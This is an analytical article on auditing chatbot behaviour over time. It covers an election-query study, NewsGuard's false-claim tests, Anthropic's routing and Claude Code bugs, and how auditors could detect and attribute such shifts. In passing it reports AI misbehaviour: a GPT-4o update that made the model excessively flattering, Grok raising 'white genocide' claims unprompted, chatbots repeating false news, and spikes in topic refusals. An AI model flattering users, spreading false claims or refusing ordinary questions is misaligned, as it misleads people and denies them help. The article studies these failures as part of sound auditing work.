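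The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 versions, once plainly and 21 times with an added phrase such as "I am a Republican" or "Please cite your sources". To these 12,606 queries they added 32 questions from standard tests of math, general knowledge and medicine. Eight of the models had no internet access. Perplexity's model could search the web, and the researchers built three more systems that could by connecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google. The study cost them $33,482, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. They left out chat products, partly because they would have needed new accounts every day to stop earlier questions from influencing later answers.

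Of the 573 questions, 158 should have had the same answer throughout the campaign, including questions about how voter registration works. The other 415 were about candidates, predictions and other matters the campaign could affect. A model without internet access cannot learn about new events, so a lasting change in its answers must come from the provider or from the auditor's own setup.

To compare such varied answers, Cen and colleagues converted each one into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer, *u*, was from the average answer to the same question over the whole study, *v*:

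*distance = 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|)*

A lasting change usually appears as a step in the distance between each answer and the study's average. But if a model switched from one answer to another exactly halfway through the study, in mid-September, both answers would be equally far from the average and there would be no step. The method could therefore have missed a lasting change at that point. Comparing every answer with a fixed baseline from July would avoid this problem.

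### Three sudden changes in the election study

Cen and colleagues found abrupt changes on September 3, September 24 and October 2. Only the last has a known cause. They used the alias gpt-4o, which OpenAI switched from the May snapshot to the August snapshot on October 2 or 3. GPT-4o was the only model that changed.

On September 3, answers from several Claude and GPT models changed slightly, mostly on questions about predictions and exit polls. When asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had usually begun by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible, but now it began with an apology. Cen and colleagues could not explain the change, which is especially puzzling for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku because the researchers had used fixed snapshots of both.

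A change in the auditors' own software seems at least as likely as two competing companies changing their systems on the same day. The auditors began using a different version of Perplexity's model on September 3, so they may have edited their script that day. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no step, which counts against this explanation, but its answers varied so much from day to day that a small step would have been hard to see.

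The September 24 change is also unexplained. It affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about the campaign but not its answers to questions whose answers should have stayed the same. In one answer, "a net unfavorable rating" for Kamala Harris became "the challenges she faces in public perception".

Another step, around October 11, probably came from the study's design. To save money, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens. The version of GPT-4o with Google search began to reach this limit more often, so more of its answers were incomplete.

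Cen and colleagues also found irregular daily variation. They could not explain it, because they had set the temperature to zero for the models without internet access, which removes random sampling. The rounding effects that Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated in 2025 are a likely cause.

The study also found that answers can depend heavily on the question's wording. Every model's answers varied with the user's stated identity. Gemini 1.0 Pro's varied most, while GPT-4o's were most sensitive to political affiliation. The researchers also inferred an election winner from GPT-4o's exit poll predictions, and some questions pointed to Harris and others to Trump.

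### Do chatbots repeat more false news than before?

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has tested leading chatbots since July 2024. According to its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*, each round tests every chatbot with 30 prompts based on ten false claims from the news. The prompts imitate three kinds of user: someone asking innocently, someone who already believes the claim, and someone who wants help spreading it.

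NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18 percent of answers in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. The table gives percentages for these two rounds and six others. The last column excludes prompts that the chatbots declined to answer.

| NewsGuard round | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim | False share of answers given |
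|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 26 |
| December 2024 | 40 | 22 | 38 | 51 |
| March 2025 | 31 | 11 | 58 | 35 |
| April 2025 | 28 | 13 | 58 | 33 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 21 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

The trend depends largely on which months are compared. From August to August the rate nearly doubled, but from July to July it fell by a third. August 2024 had the lowest rate of the eight rounds, and the rate was higher in December 2024 than in August 2025. The eight rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If they differed only by chance, the difference between two rounds would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so a 17-point rise would not be very unusual.

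The August rise is partly due to chatbots declining fewer prompts. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that companies had made their chatbots answer more prompts and given them access to the web. In August 2024, chatbots answered 69 percent of the prompts and were wrong in 26 percent of those answers, so they repeated false claims for about 18 percent of all prompts. If they had answered every prompt with the same error rate, that figure would have been 26 percent. This difference accounts for 8 of the 17 points. The drop in refusals may explain more of the rise, because the prompts that chatbots used to decline were perhaps the hardest.

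Whether chatbots became worse also depends on how the auditor counts refusals. NewsGuard (2025) reports a broader fail rate that counts a refusal as a failure, and this rate fell from 49 to 35 percent over the same year. Readers who want chatbots to correct false claims would call that progress, but those who mainly worry about chatbots spreading false claims would not.

The questions also change every month. NewsGuard suggests that the rate may have been low in July 2025 because there was less breaking news. In June, by contrast, six of 11 chatbots repeated a claim that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran. NewsGuard asked about the claim six days after it first appeared, by which time several established news outlets had published it. The May 2025 round was entirely about a Russian propaganda network, so its 24 percent fail rate is hard to compare with those of other months.

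NewsGuard could include the same set of long-debunked claims in every round. If chatbots began to repeat those more often, a busy news month could not be the reason. It could also test each new claim at fixed ages, such as three and thirty days after the claim first appears, which would make the rounds more comparable.

The results for individual chatbots are even less precise. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated 10 percent of the claims and Gemini 16.67 percent. Each was given 30 prompts, so they differed by two answers. Perplexity changed much more, from debunking every claim in August 2024 to repeating almost half of the claims in August 2025, but each result still depends on only ten claims.

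NewsGuard now runs the test quarterly. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28 percent of the time, close to the average of the earlier rounds. NewsGuard tested them again in May 2026, but its public summary does not give a rate. NewsGuard sells AI companies testing and licenses to its database of false claims, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they need these services.

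A later test had a more favorable result. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. This does not show that chatbots have improved since January, because the later test included fewer chatbots, covered only state propaganda and left out prompts from users who want to spread a claim.

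NPR showed Microsoft the searches for which Bing's AI summary had failed, and those searches no longer produce a summary. Google said it had already updated some answers. If NPR repeated the same questions, it might measure only how well the companies had fixed those answers. An auditor can avoid this by showing the company some of the failures and keeping similar questions private for the next round.

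In the BBC's test from early 2025, 19 percent of answers introduced factual errors. The BBC later joined the European Broadcasting Union in a larger study with broadcasters from other countries. The larger study represents more of the public, but comparing the two can show a trend only for the assistants, languages and kinds of question that both scored in the same way.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

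Failures that a provider has confirmed are a better test of the method, because the auditor knows that something went wrong. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. The Decoder reports that one sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code in answers, and the third made the system choose poorer responses too often.

The routing bug began on August 5, according to dates from Anthropic that Willison (2025) quotes. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), this affected 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent at the peak on August 31, after Anthropic changed how it spread requests among its servers. On September 12, more than five weeks after the bug began, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality*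 (2025), that it had found the causes of the quality problems.

Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by Willison, that its own tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. AI Watchman was running at the time but did not test Claude.

How many questions would an outside auditor have needed? Suppose Claude normally passes 90 percent of a set of tasks but only 60 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 16 percent of requests go there, the average pass rate is:

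*0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 60% = 85.2%*

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from *p₁* to *p₂* at the usual 5 percent threshold, the auditor needs about this many independent queries in each period:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²*

For a fall from 90 to 85.2 percent, *n* is about 735. If months of earlier rounds had already measured the normal rate very precisely, about 340 new queries would be enough.

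That is feasible, but 16 percent was the share in the worst hour. At 8 percent, the auditor would need about 2,700 queries in each period. At the initial 0.8 percent, the pass rate would fall by only 0.24 points, and the auditor would need about 248,000 queries in each period. A continuous audit might therefore have caught the bug at the end of August, but almost certainly not in the bug's first three weeks.

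Choosing better tasks would help more than running extra queries. Suppose the auditor used only tasks that Claude normally always passes, and that Claude failed a third of them on the wrong servers. If 16 percent of requests went to those servers, 30 queries would have an 80 percent chance of producing at least one failure. Real models are rarely so reliable, but easy tasks with answers that software can check are clearly useful for detecting this kind of fault. To detect the bug that inserted odd characters, the auditor could scan ordinary English answers for letters from other alphabets.

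The calculation also assumes that every query had the same independent chance of going to the wrong server, but the routing was "sticky", meaning that later requests tended to go to the same kind of server as earlier ones. If it had been completely sticky, an auditor with one account would have had an 84 percent chance of never reaching a wrong server, however many queries they sent. With ten independently routed accounts, the chance that at least one was affected would have been 83 percent. If one was, about 50 queries per account in each period would usually have revealed the problem, even with a stricter threshold for testing ten accounts.

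Whether an audit caught the routing bug would also have depended on the host. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). An audit there would have missed it while Anthropic's own customers were getting worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems (its postmortem is dated September 17).

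### Failures that an API audit would miss

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes and says the API was not affected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed the change on April 7. An auditor using Claude Code's default settings could have noticed the drop in reasoning tokens, if the tool showed how many were used. An audit that used the API and set its own effort level would have missed the change.

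On March 26, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it kept doing so at every later turn. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. A panel of single questions would have missed it, even inside Claude Code. To catch it, an auditor would have had to start a programming task, leave it for more than an hour and then continue.

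The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic found no problem in its usual tests, but performance fell by 3 percent on one test in a broader set, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. If that meant a fall from 90 to 87 percent, an auditor would have needed to run about 1,770 tasks before the change and as many again within those four days to detect the drop.

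Altered system prompts were also behind Grok's failures on X in 2025. In May, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. A panel of questions about South Africa might have caught this, but a few ordinary questions on other subjects would have shown more clearly how strange the behavior was. The auditor would have had to ask them on X, because Grok's instructions there might not apply to the API. Rounds would also have had to be frequent, since a daily round has only a 50 percent chance of catching a faulty instruction that lasts 12 hours.

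In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days because it had made the model too flattering. A factual quiz could have missed the change. A better panel would have included users describing bad plans or their own bad behavior, as in the Reddit test that Wang and colleagues used. The change might have appeared in an API alias that followed ChatGPT's model, but probably not in a dated snapshot. If the update was in use for four days, a weekly test round had a 57 percent chance of running during that time.

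| Incident | Suitable panel | Where to ask | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Easy tasks with checkable answers, from several accounts | Anthropic's own API | Daily, with hundreds of queries |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Programming sessions, some with a pause of over an hour | Claude Code | Weekly for the first two changes, daily for the third |
| Grok, 2025 | Everyday questions on many subjects | Replies on X | Every few hours |
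| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Conversations that invite flattery | ChatGPT, or an alias that follows it | Daily |

The right panel is easier to choose after a failure than before it. A general audit could prepare for all four with a small set of varied conversations in each major product, but small daily samples would catch only large changes. Users' complaints may remain the first warning of smaller ones. Anthropic says specific examples posted by users helped it find the problems in Claude Code.

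### What it takes to name a cause

Even when an auditor detects a real change, the reason may remain unknown. Five kinds of evidence help to narrow it down.

- **Timing.** The change has to come after the supposed cause, and the auditor should know its date as precisely as possible. A close match is weak evidence if the auditor looked for an event only afterward. If a topic is in the news in one week out of three, a third of all random shifts on that topic will seem to have a political explanation.
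- **A control topic.** If answers on an unrelated subject changed just as much, the cause is probably not specific to the topic.
- **A control model.** A change in models from several companies at once suggests an outside event or a fault in the audit. A change in one company's models points to that company.
- **A rerun.** Besides testing for chance, a rerun with the old script or on an old snapshot, if it still exists, can rule out a change in the auditor's own software.
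- **Confirmation by the provider.** Only the provider can say what it changed and why. Its account may be incomplete, so the auditor should check that the confirmed change fits the dates and the affected models.

The October 2 step in the election study meets most of these standards because the date matches a documented update and only the updated model changed. The September 3 step also has a precise date, but judging by the control models, a single provider's decision is unlikely to explain it. Cen and colleagues could have tested whether their software was responsible by rerunning its earlier version on the fixed Claude snapshots.

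Metaxa and Engler note that, in AI Watchman's results, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel may have risen in August 2025 during attacks on Gaza, and GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose in September while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication. They acknowledge that the timing does not prove a causal link but suggest that the shifts may reflect companies' internal policy decisions.

The war had been going on for almost two years, so it does not explain why the change for Israel came in late August. Neither related topics nor GPT-5 showed a similar rise, which makes a general OpenAI policy on the subject less likely. A narrower filter on GPT-4.1 is still possible, and so is chance.

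The Texas debate is a closer match in time. But GPT-5's refusals returned to normal a week later, even though the legislature went on to pass the bill. GPT-4.1's refusals rose just as GPT-5's fell. A deliberate response to the bill would more likely have affected both models at once and lasted longer. The reruns of GPT-4.1 do not show why it refused, and OpenAI has not announced a policy change that would explain either shift.

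Scheduled events allow a stronger test. Before a court ruling or an election, an auditor can preregister the comparison, then collect answers repeatedly for several weeks before and after the event. If refusals rose only on the chosen topic and only in one company's models, the event would be a much more plausible explanation than one found afterward. The auditor would still need to ask the company whether it changed a rule because of the event or released an unrelated update that week.
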